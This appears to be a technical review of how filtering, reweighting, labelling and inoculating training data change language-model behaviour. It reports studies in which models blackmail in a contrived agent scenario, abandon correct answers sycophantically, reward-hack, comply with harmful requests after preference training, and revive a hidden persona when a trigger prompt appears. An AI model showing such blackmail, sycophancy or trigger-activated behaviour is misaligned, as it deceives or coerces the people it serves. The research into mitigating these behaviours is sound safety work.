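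Relearning can also become easier as a model's general ability improves. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data with 97% of documents about the programming language Rust removed. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When training on Rust resumed, halving the gap took only 2.1% as many tokens as an unfiltered model uses to get that far from scratch. Their experiments with capital cities suggest why. A late version of the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capitals as the real one, so it must already have picked up something about the real capitals from other text.

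The effects of filtering still lasted longer than those of unlearning in these studies. Chess models that had never trained on responses to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it.

Glarou and Jaggi made filtering harder to undo by adding one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that raised the model's loss on the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, recovering the removed knowledge then took 20 times as many tokens as after document filtering alone, though this was still only about 2 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the removed subject, but this did not clearly help and often raised the model's scores. They suspect that even false text made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

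For an open-weight model, access to training material may therefore matter more than computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover biology and other subjects, cost over $200,000 to create. Filtering offers more protection when the removed material is scarce or secret than when an attacker can download it.

### Spillover into legitimate subjects

General tests can miss damage to subjects close to the one removed. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much filtering raised the loss on correct exam answers in models with 1 billion parameters:

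| Filter | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Both filters reduced knowledge of biology about a third as much as knowledge of medicine, and almost no knowledge of general subjects was lost. Token filtering caused larger losses in both medicine and biology, so these figures are consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering preserves more biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Chen and colleagues also found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed knowledge of chemistry and biology.

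Some spillover comes from discarding harmless documents. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. A version limited to documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the target subject removed only 0.94%, so most of the documents the strong filter removed were probably about something else.

But a narrower filter may leave too much behind. Sindlinger and colleagues removed fact-supporting sentences from Wikipedia, yet of 3,221 well-supported facts, the full model knew only 261 that the filtered model did not. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model still predicted many facts in Persian after every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves of the fact was removed. A broader removal, covering 8.5% of the Persian tokens, worked better, and removing a similar amount at random did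 not have the same effect. Developers may have to remove much of the surrounding subject to remove a fact.

Stricter filtering does not always make the removed knowledge much harder to restore. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model trained on Wikipedia without biology took 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn the subject after strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering.

### Supplying the missing facts in a document

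A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge, although a person with the same tool could also find the documents directly.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using relevant passages in the prompt, so it complements filtering. But none of the safeguards, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage.

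A filtered model can still use documents supplied to it, which can be an advantage when the model runs only on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a sensitive subject out of the model, then give approved researchers access to a database on that subject. The model could then help them with legitimate work without making the same knowledge available to every other user.

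## Removing examples from fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so developers can remove suspicious examples, retrain and see what changes. This stage seems to determine much of Gemini's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that versions with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests.

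The natural procedure has five steps:

1. Name a behaviour, and write test questions and scoring rules for it.
2. Score every training example for how much it is likely to contribute to the behaviour.
3. Remove the highest-scoring examples.
4. Retrain from the same starting model and repeat the test.
5. Remove the same number of examples at random, retrain, and compare the results.

Filtering needs to be compared with removing the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can weaken any behaviour. Suppose a behaviour appears in 60% of answers after full training and in 48% after the top quarter of examples is removed. If removing a random quarter also gives 48%, then choosing the top quarter made no difference.

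### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026) applied this procedure to OLMo 3 7B and found that it mostly failed. They started from the model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that focuses on mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction-following. They then trained a small set of add-on weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's SFT data.

They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To score the examples, they used four families of methods:

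- A language model read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, compared each example with synthetic replies that strongly showed or lacked the behaviour.
- An activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations in the same direction on the example as on questions that draw out the behaviour.
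- EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation, estimated each example's effect.

Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was generally no better than removing random ones, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A 10% cut was 50 times the size of this group and could have removed all of it, but the model still told users no less often that their feelings were valid. For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed increasingly large portions of the data, and removing the examples chosen by the language model never worked better than removing random ones.

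One apparent success was probably a failed training run. After the probe removed examples linked to ethical frameworks, the model cited such frameworks less, but it also scored like the original model on every other behaviour.

The same methods worked much better in a positive control, a test in which the researchers knew the right answer. They mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, and the researchers used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

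| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model | 5,837 | 0% |

The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC, but the resulting misalignment rate was half as high as with EK-FAC, so the examples it removed may have been more influential. Some of the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

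The control was much easier than the main experiment, because half the data was harmful and all the harmful examples were about one subject, but it does show that the scoring methods can work. The main experiment used only 100 questions per behaviour, so it could have missed small effects. The cheaply trained model also gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3.

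### Behaviours that appear without relevant examples

When Rosser and Lee next trained the model on coding problems alone, it still became more likely to lean liberal and to present both sides. It also used more bold text and validated feelings more often, though these increases were smaller than with the full data. Refusals did not increase, but they returned when the researchers added back the quarter of the data that scored highest for refusal. Refusal therefore depended on identifiable examples, while the other behaviours could arise from largely unrelated data.

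The model may already have had many of these behaviours before fine-tuning. At that stage, its replies often strayed from the question, and only 14.5% were usable answers. Starting its reasoning with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model in every respect except refusal. The difference disappeared for some behaviours but remained clear for bold text, validating feelings and refusal. The researchers also cut off replies just before a behaviour appeared and let each model continue. The results suggested that refusal and validating feelings were the only behaviours the model learned from fine-tuning.

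OLMo's mid-training data includes material similar to its SFT data, so earlier exposure could explain why filtering the SFT data did so little. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the tests on a version of the model without mid-training, which they had to train for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for the behaviour of validating feelings. But the models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

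The strangest result came when Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training examples and the fine-tuned model still used bold just as often. A commenter attempted a quick replication with an AI model and found that removing the markers did reduce bold text, provided that it covered the right data and not only the coding examples. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the original model's answers, compared with Rosser and Lee's 29%, possibly because the test questions differed. The replication was informal and could contain mistakes, but the bold-text result is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

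### Replacing replies instead of dropping prompts

A team at Google DeepMind compared removal with replacement in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). It studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- negative emotion, when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong
- date confusion, when the model summarises a document from 2026 and doubts that the year is really 2026
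- blackmail, in a contrived scenario that gives a model acting as an agent the opportunity

The team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with replies from a different source. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both behaviours largely disappeared with the dataset's original replies, which other companies' models had written. Results with replies from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 supported the same conclusion.

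After training on OLMo's replies, Gemini noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often, but it was less likely to act on it. Reduced capability alone therefore does not explain why the blackmail disappeared.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern, falling when Gemini trained on OLMo's prompts regardless of which model wrote the replies. It may come from Gemini's own prompts or from how Gemini replies to them, but the team did not investigate further.

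Next, the team mixed Gemini's and OLMo's replies at random. Date confusion rose nearly in proportion to the share of Gemini replies. The blackmail results were noisier, but a smaller share of Gemini replies seemed to be enough.

The team then changed only selected prompts. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts (7.3%) for which either model's reply mentioned a date. For blackmail, it chose the 540 prompts (5.4%) for which either reply involved role-play. Both traits responded in the same way:

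| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | OLMo's replies | Present |
| OLMo's replies | Gemini's replies | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's replies | Almost unchanged |

The arithmetic of a single update may explain why replacing a reply works when dropping its prompt does not. If, partway through training, the model gives a sceptical remark about the date a probability of 0.3, a replacement reply that goes straight to the summary pushes the remark's logit down with a strength of 0.3. A dropped prompt doesn't push the logit either way, so the model's response to dates depends on what it has learned from the other 9,266 replies, all of which Gemini wrote. The team similarly suggests that related behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap.

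The team thinks Gemini blackmails in this scenario because it readily plays a role. Training that passes on this readiness would then also pass on the blackmail, even though the two have no obvious connection.

Blackmail was also easy to introduce. In one run, the team used Gemini's replies for only 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or OLMo had refused to answer. OLMo's replies made up the other 99.1% of the data, yet blackmail increased. A proportional effect would have closed only about 1% of the gap between training on OLMo's replies and training on Gemini's. Nearly every selection the team tried affected blackmail, so these 89 were probably not special.

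### Where removal succeeded, and where the same method failed

Some of the best evidence for filtering comes from a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had refused before, but only if the request included a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit.

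To find out why the model had started giving harmful replies, researchers calculated how its activations differed between those replies and its earlier refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected replies matched this pattern. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply usually complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused.

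| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping pairs worked better than removing them, as replacement did for Gemini, because the swapped pairs trained the model to refuse. However, swapping slightly lowered scores on a mathematics test. Removing the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction-following, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. The ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the $30 ranking did best when they removed 30,000.

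The same method failed on another behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, almost a quarter of the data, did not lower the rate.

The dataset contained no clear examples of the behaviour to remove. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. The behaviour seems to have come from the choice of models that wrote the replies. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After training on these pairs alone, a model abandoned correct answers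 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with replies from different pairs of source models. The best predictor of the result was:

ln(preferred model's rate ÷ rejected model's rate)

This measure is zero when the two source models are equally sycophantic and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. It explained 76% of the variation between the trained models. Choosing source models with similar rates of sycophancy may therefore work where removing individual pairs did not. The study covered only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

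A random 75,000 pairs produced as much sycophancy as the full dataset, so a developer could delete over 70% of the data at random without reducing the effect. Harmful advice can be even more redundant. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad career advice, about 295 examples, caused about as much misalignment as the full set. Yet in Rosser and Lee's control, 163 risky examples escaped the best filter and caused no measurable misalignment. The two studies used different models and subjects, and the surrounding data also differed. Paulo and colleagues trained on the 295 examples alone, while the 163 made up less than 3% of the data left after filtering.

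Filtering has also worked on other narrow datasets. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the most influential examples from sets of misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mathematical mistakes made models less malicious.

Removing an entire source of training data can also remove useful training. Anthropic found that training on business skills and dealing with adversarial agents had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, so it left this training out of Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that honesty improved considerably. But prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) succeeded more often, with one success rate rising from 0.07% to 0.26%. Mowshowitz suspects that leaving out the training caused this increase. Other changes between the two versions could have contributed.

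### Four explanations for failed filters

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples of a behaviour, and the model generalizes from these to stronger forms. The smooth rise in date confusion fits this explanation, since each Gemini reply could add a little confusion. But it is harder to see how coding problems could contain enough mild examples to make a model lean liberal.

Another possibility is that replies carry traits of the model that wrote them, even when no single reply shows the trait. The sycophancy experiments strongly support this, because reversing the labels on the same replies nearly eliminated the behaviour. The Gemini results also support it, but they do not look like subliminal learning in the strict sense, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same parameters. The trained models also differed from the models that wrote their training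 replies, showing less date confusion but more blackmail.

A third explanation, the persona account, is that coding problems strengthened an assistant persona in OLMo, and the persona's other habits came with it. This does not explain why refusal, a typical habit of assistants, failed to appear too. The three Gemini traits also responded differently to the same changes, so the model cannot have learned them all as a single unit.

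If the fine-tuning data does not determine how the model should respond to some kind of prompt, the model may respond as it learned to earlier. A single opening word brought out several behaviours in OLMo before any fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. It may also explain why Gemini, after training on OLMo's prompts and replies, still expressed more negative emotion than OLMo did. But pretraining cannot have made date confusion or blackmail permanent, because changing the replies removed both.

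Earlier training best explains most of the OLMo behaviours, while the source of the replies best explains sycophancy and two of the Gemini traits. A filter that scores examples one at a time is poorly suited to addressing either cause.

### Signs that removal will work

Reading the data is not a reliable way to tell, because harmless-looking examples can still change behaviour, and machine-learning researchers correctly predicted such side effects only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, in a test by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Several other signs are more informative:

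- **The starting model lacks the behaviour.** A developer can check this by writing the first few words of a reply and letting the model continue. This sign is not enough alone, since fine-tuning also seems to have taught OLMo to validate feelings, yet filtering barely affected that habit.
- **Unrelated data does not produce it.** Training on coding problems left OLMo's refusals unchanged, and adding the suspected examples brought them back.
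- **The highest-scoring examples show it openly, or share a source.** Xiao and Aranguri's top pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Blank and colleagues found no comparable pairs for sycophancy.
- **A small random sample does not produce it at full strength.** If it does, a filter has to catch nearly every relevant example, or leave the few it misses heavily outnumbered.

Retraining took most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project, so it makes sense to begin by examining the starting model and the highest-scoring examples, which requires no new training. Goodfire also reports a method for predicting, before training, what a model will learn from preference data. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in what a model learned. If the early results are promising, a developer can retrain with the suspected examples removed and compare several of these runs with runs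 where examples were removed at random. The retrained model also has to remain a competent assistant, because otherwise a failed training run could be mistaken for a successful filter.

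## Reweighting or labelling instead of removing, and testing the result

Deleting an example is not always the best way to undo its effect. Replacing Gemini's replies removed traits that dropping the same prompts did not remove. Developers can also keep an example but change its weight in the loss, label it, or confine what the model learns from it to parameters that they later delete.

### Reweighting after a filter

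In 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. Its report *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an unexpected side effect. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

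The filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the filter's classifiers were themselves biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* also mentions both problems. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and a filter leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog restores the original balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, with equal numbers of each, and used this weight:

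weight of an image = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, images like it are four times as common there as in the filtered set, so the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had made less common.

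Reweighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions to within 1% of their original values. Fine-tuning the filtered model with the same weighting also moved its outputs much closer to the unfiltered model's on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

Reweighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely. A large weight also acts like extra copies of an image, so giving a weight of 4 to a rare photograph of a private person could make the model more likely to memorise it.

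### When weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting some training examples more heavily than others can lose its effect if training goes on long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relationship to that number. The same happened with BERT, a language model, when it was trained to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, but only after more than 100 passes, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

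The explanation is that these networks can classify every training example correctly, so they do not have to trade one class off against the other. The cross-entropy loss then keeps falling as the logits grow. For an example that the model already classifies correctly by a margin of m logits, the gradient is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives:

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. If the margins of one cat and one dog add up to 11, and the dog is weighted 256 times as heavily, the two gradients balance when the dividing line is about 75% of the way from the dog to the cat. Once the margins have grown to a total of 110, the line is only 52.5% of the way, close to the halfway point where it would be without weights.

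L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect because it stops the logits from growing indefinitely. But the result then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the loss weights. Discarding examples of one class changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct the imbalance.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can still improve generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps.

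This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because the prompt "a ceo" has many correct images, whereas a photograph of a cat has one correct label. The model therefore has to divide its probability among the images. If 10% of the matching training images show women and each gets a weight of 2, while the rest get a weight of 1, the weighted loss is lowest when women appear in 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of the generated images, however long training lasts. Most next-word prediction also has several correct answers, so weights should keep more of their effect in pretraining than in repeated passes over a small fine-tuning set with one fixed answer to each prompt.

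Reweighting can also be a poor way to suppress bad text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. Weighting each passage by an exponential function of its quality score made the outputs only slightly better and noticeably reduced the models' general ability.

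### Labelling bad text in pretraining

Labelling was the best method overall in that study. Korbak and colleagues put a marker, "good" or "bad", before each sentence or line of code. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, each after its own marker, and the researchers put the "good" marker before everything they asked it to write. Its outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

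Filtering was also effective, but for personal information and code formatting, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Labelling mostly preserved that ability, although filtering did better on a test of writing working code. Models trained with labels remained vulnerable to determined users. Their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly effective hostile prompts, with no sign of levelling off.

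Labels seem to work better when training includes them from the start. The score for personal information was 0.0013 for the model that had labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when labels were introduced only in the second half, and 0.0023 when they were introduced in the last tenth. Maini and colleagues found a larger gap. After their mathematics fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time if harm tags had been used only in the later instruction training, compared with about 8% if they had been used in pretraining.

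They inserted their tag at random points in harmful passages, at 5% of positions, rather than at the start of a sentence, so that the model learned to predict it near such text. As the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

A biased classifier can cause problems whether it is used to label training text or to filter it. If it labels harmless writing in a minority dialect as bad, a model that always writes in "good" mode will probably avoid that dialect. But the model has at least learned to read the dialect, which it might not have done if a filter had removed the text.

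### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. During training, a developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which this reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

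The size of a single update helps to explain the method. If a bad reply has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, training on it pushes its logit up with strength 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so the model has less to learn. The method therefore needs a behaviour that a prompt can bring out, because an instruction that raises the probability only to 0.02 still leaves a push of 0.98.

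Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech that the model refused to write, and flattery in a base model that did not reliably follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in all three. As an alternative, they trained a small set of add-on weights to produce the bad behaviour, attached it while a second set learned the task, and then discarded the first set. This worked in all three cases, but the uncertainty across nine experiments was too large to say how much better it was than existing methods.

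An inoculated model can also keep the behaviour and show it when a prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was nearly 100% with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time, although they differed only in random seed.

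A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Whether the method works therefore depends heavily on details that are hard to judge in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring a behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the results better than similarity of wording, though only for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

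### Inoculating only the bad examples

The trigger problem resembles the one in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, in which a model associated a trait with a name because clean examples lacked that name. With inoculation, the developer wants the model to associate the bad behaviour only with the instruction. If every example has the instruction, the data don't show how the model should behave without it.

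In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore added the instruction only to examples that might be bad. They used six datasets in which 95% of the examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as useful historical background and dangerous sports advice. The other 5% showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these clean examples to make up 25% of training and paired each with one of many prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait.

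Compared with inoculating everything, this reduced the unwanted trait in all six datasets and preserved more of the wanted one on average. Filtering would have left only the clean 5%. Training on that subset alone preserved much less of the wanted trait, and training on it for longer made the replies worse.

Mistaking bad examples for clean ones substantially increased the unwanted trait, while giving clean examples the instruction made little difference. A developer using this method should therefore add the instruction to any example they are unsure about.

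Anyone who used the instruction could still elicit the trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad replies under the instruction with clean ones, the trait weakened roughly in proportion to the drop in the share of bad replies. This fits the earlier baseline, because good and bad replies were competing in the same context.

### When a model learns what the label rejects

A model can learn content that its training text describes as false or unwanted, a failure called negation neglect. The words after a warning still count toward the loss, so if a document opens with a warning and then spends 500 words on a false claim about vermilion, training makes those words more probable. The model may learn to connect the claim with the warning, but it may also learn the claim itself.

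In a related failure, the Hitler persona returned after an instruction never to adopt such characters, because the topic of the instruction influenced the model more than the word "never" did. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that distressing sentences kept about half their effect when the training data presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet.

It should be safer to make the correction part of the content, as Maini and colleagues did when they rewrote harmful pages as explanations. Another option is to mask the loss on the false claim, so that the model trains only on the correction. In either case, a developer has to test the model on questions without the warning.

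A marker with no earlier meaning might avoid some of these problems. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents stating that AI systems misbehave only where this token appears. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. The method did not work reliably in models with 30 or 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall. Prompts similar to the training prompts also brought the misbehaviour back.

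### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering out a whole subject requires labels that miss very little of it. Glarou and Jaggi found that the threshold with the best balance of misses and false alarms would have left 15% of medical documents in the data, so they instead removed the highest-scoring fifth of all tokens.

*Beyond Data Filtering* tests a method called selective gradient masking, which tolerates more missed documents. It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and divides the data into three groups:

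| Data | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The example updates only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as other material | The model has to predict the text with the reserved weights set to zero |
| Unlabelled | The example can update all weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some documents on a subject are left unlabelled because, once the reserved weights specialise in that subject, unlabelled text about it mostly updates them too.

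The researchers measured this with English and Spanish stories, using Spanish as the language to remove. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the other weights. If a filter had missed the same text, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

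In a second experiment, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on general subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed as many fine-tuning steps to relearn biology as a model trained on strictly filtered data, and seven times as many as a model treated with a common unlearning method. It may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall, since the method hurt its performance on general subjects as much as cutting training compute by about 5%.

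These models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, so the evidence is limited to loss measurements. The researchers also expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt. Still, one training run produces two models, so a developer could give the complete one to approved researchers and release the other.

| Method | Suitable when | Main risk |
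|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | A filter has thinned out a group but not eliminated it | The weights fade in long training, or rare examples are memorised |
| Labels in pretraining | The model should recognise bad text but not write it | Users can get round the label |
| Inoculation prompting | Good and bad traits occur in the same examples | Similar or opposite prompts bring the bad trait back |
| Confinement to removable weights | A subject is easy to define but hard to label completely | Untested in large models |
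| Removal | The content itself is dangerous or private | Harmless material disappears with it |

### A test procedure

Whichever method a developer chooses, the test has to be able to reveal its likely failures:

1. Before training, write down the behaviour to change, the groups that might suffer, and the smallest loss that would matter for each. Choosing the groups afterwards makes it easy to find a difference that is only chance.
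2. Train one model on all the data, one without the flagged examples, one without an equal number of random tokens, and one for each alternative. Draw the random tokens from the same sources, so that the comparison is not between forum posts and encyclopedia articles.
3. Repeat every version with several random seeds and at more than one model size. The quarantine token would have looked like a success if the researchers had tested only the 120-billion-parameter model.
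4. Report each rare group separately from the average.
5. Include prompts that resemble the flagged examples, the label or the inoculation prompt, as well as prompts with the opposite meaning.
6. Fine-tune the finished models on harmless data and test them again. If the aim was to remove knowledge, also fine-tune them on the removed material.

Testing again after further fine-tuning can reverse a result. Right after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request. Fine-tuning on mathematics then nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests for the model with ordinary pretraining, but raised it only slightly for the models pretrained on safer data.

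### How many test questions a rare group needs

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, of which 10 concern a rare group, and a filter lowers accuracy on those 10 from 80% to 40%. The model gets four more questions wrong, which lowers its total score by 0.04 percentage points. With an overall accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the total is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000), or 0.4 points. The loss is a tenth of that, too small to detect from the total score. Detecting it reliably that way would take a larger test of the same kind, with about 16 million questions per model.

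Testing the group separately takes far fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of questions each model needs is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 40%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.16, or about 20. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 23. With only the original 10 questions, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 50%. Smaller losses need many more questions:

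| Accuracy on the group | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 20 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,091 |

The formula treats the two models' answers as independent. If both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually reduces the number of questions needed. Checking many groups requires more questions, because some groups may appear to get worse by chance. With 20 groups and no real losses, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a significant loss at the 5% level. Dividing the significance level by 20 corrects for this, but raises the number of questions needed to detect the largest fall in the table from 20 to 38.

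Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. If a group's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 14 points from that cause alone. Averaging five runs of each version reduces this to about 6 points.

### A decision about 0.5% of a corpus

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 200 million pages, and a classifier flags one million of them (0.5%) as harmful. The developer plans to offer the model only through its own servers. The numbers in this example are invented.

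Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged pages. They judge 450 to be abusive, 500 to be harmless, including medical advice and history, and 50 to give detailed instructions for causing serious harm. Thirty of the 1,000 pages are in a minority dialect, which suggests about 30,000 among all the flagged pages. The whole corpus has only 75,000 pages in that dialect, so deleting every flagged page would remove about 40% of them, even though the flagged pages are only 0.5% of the corpus.

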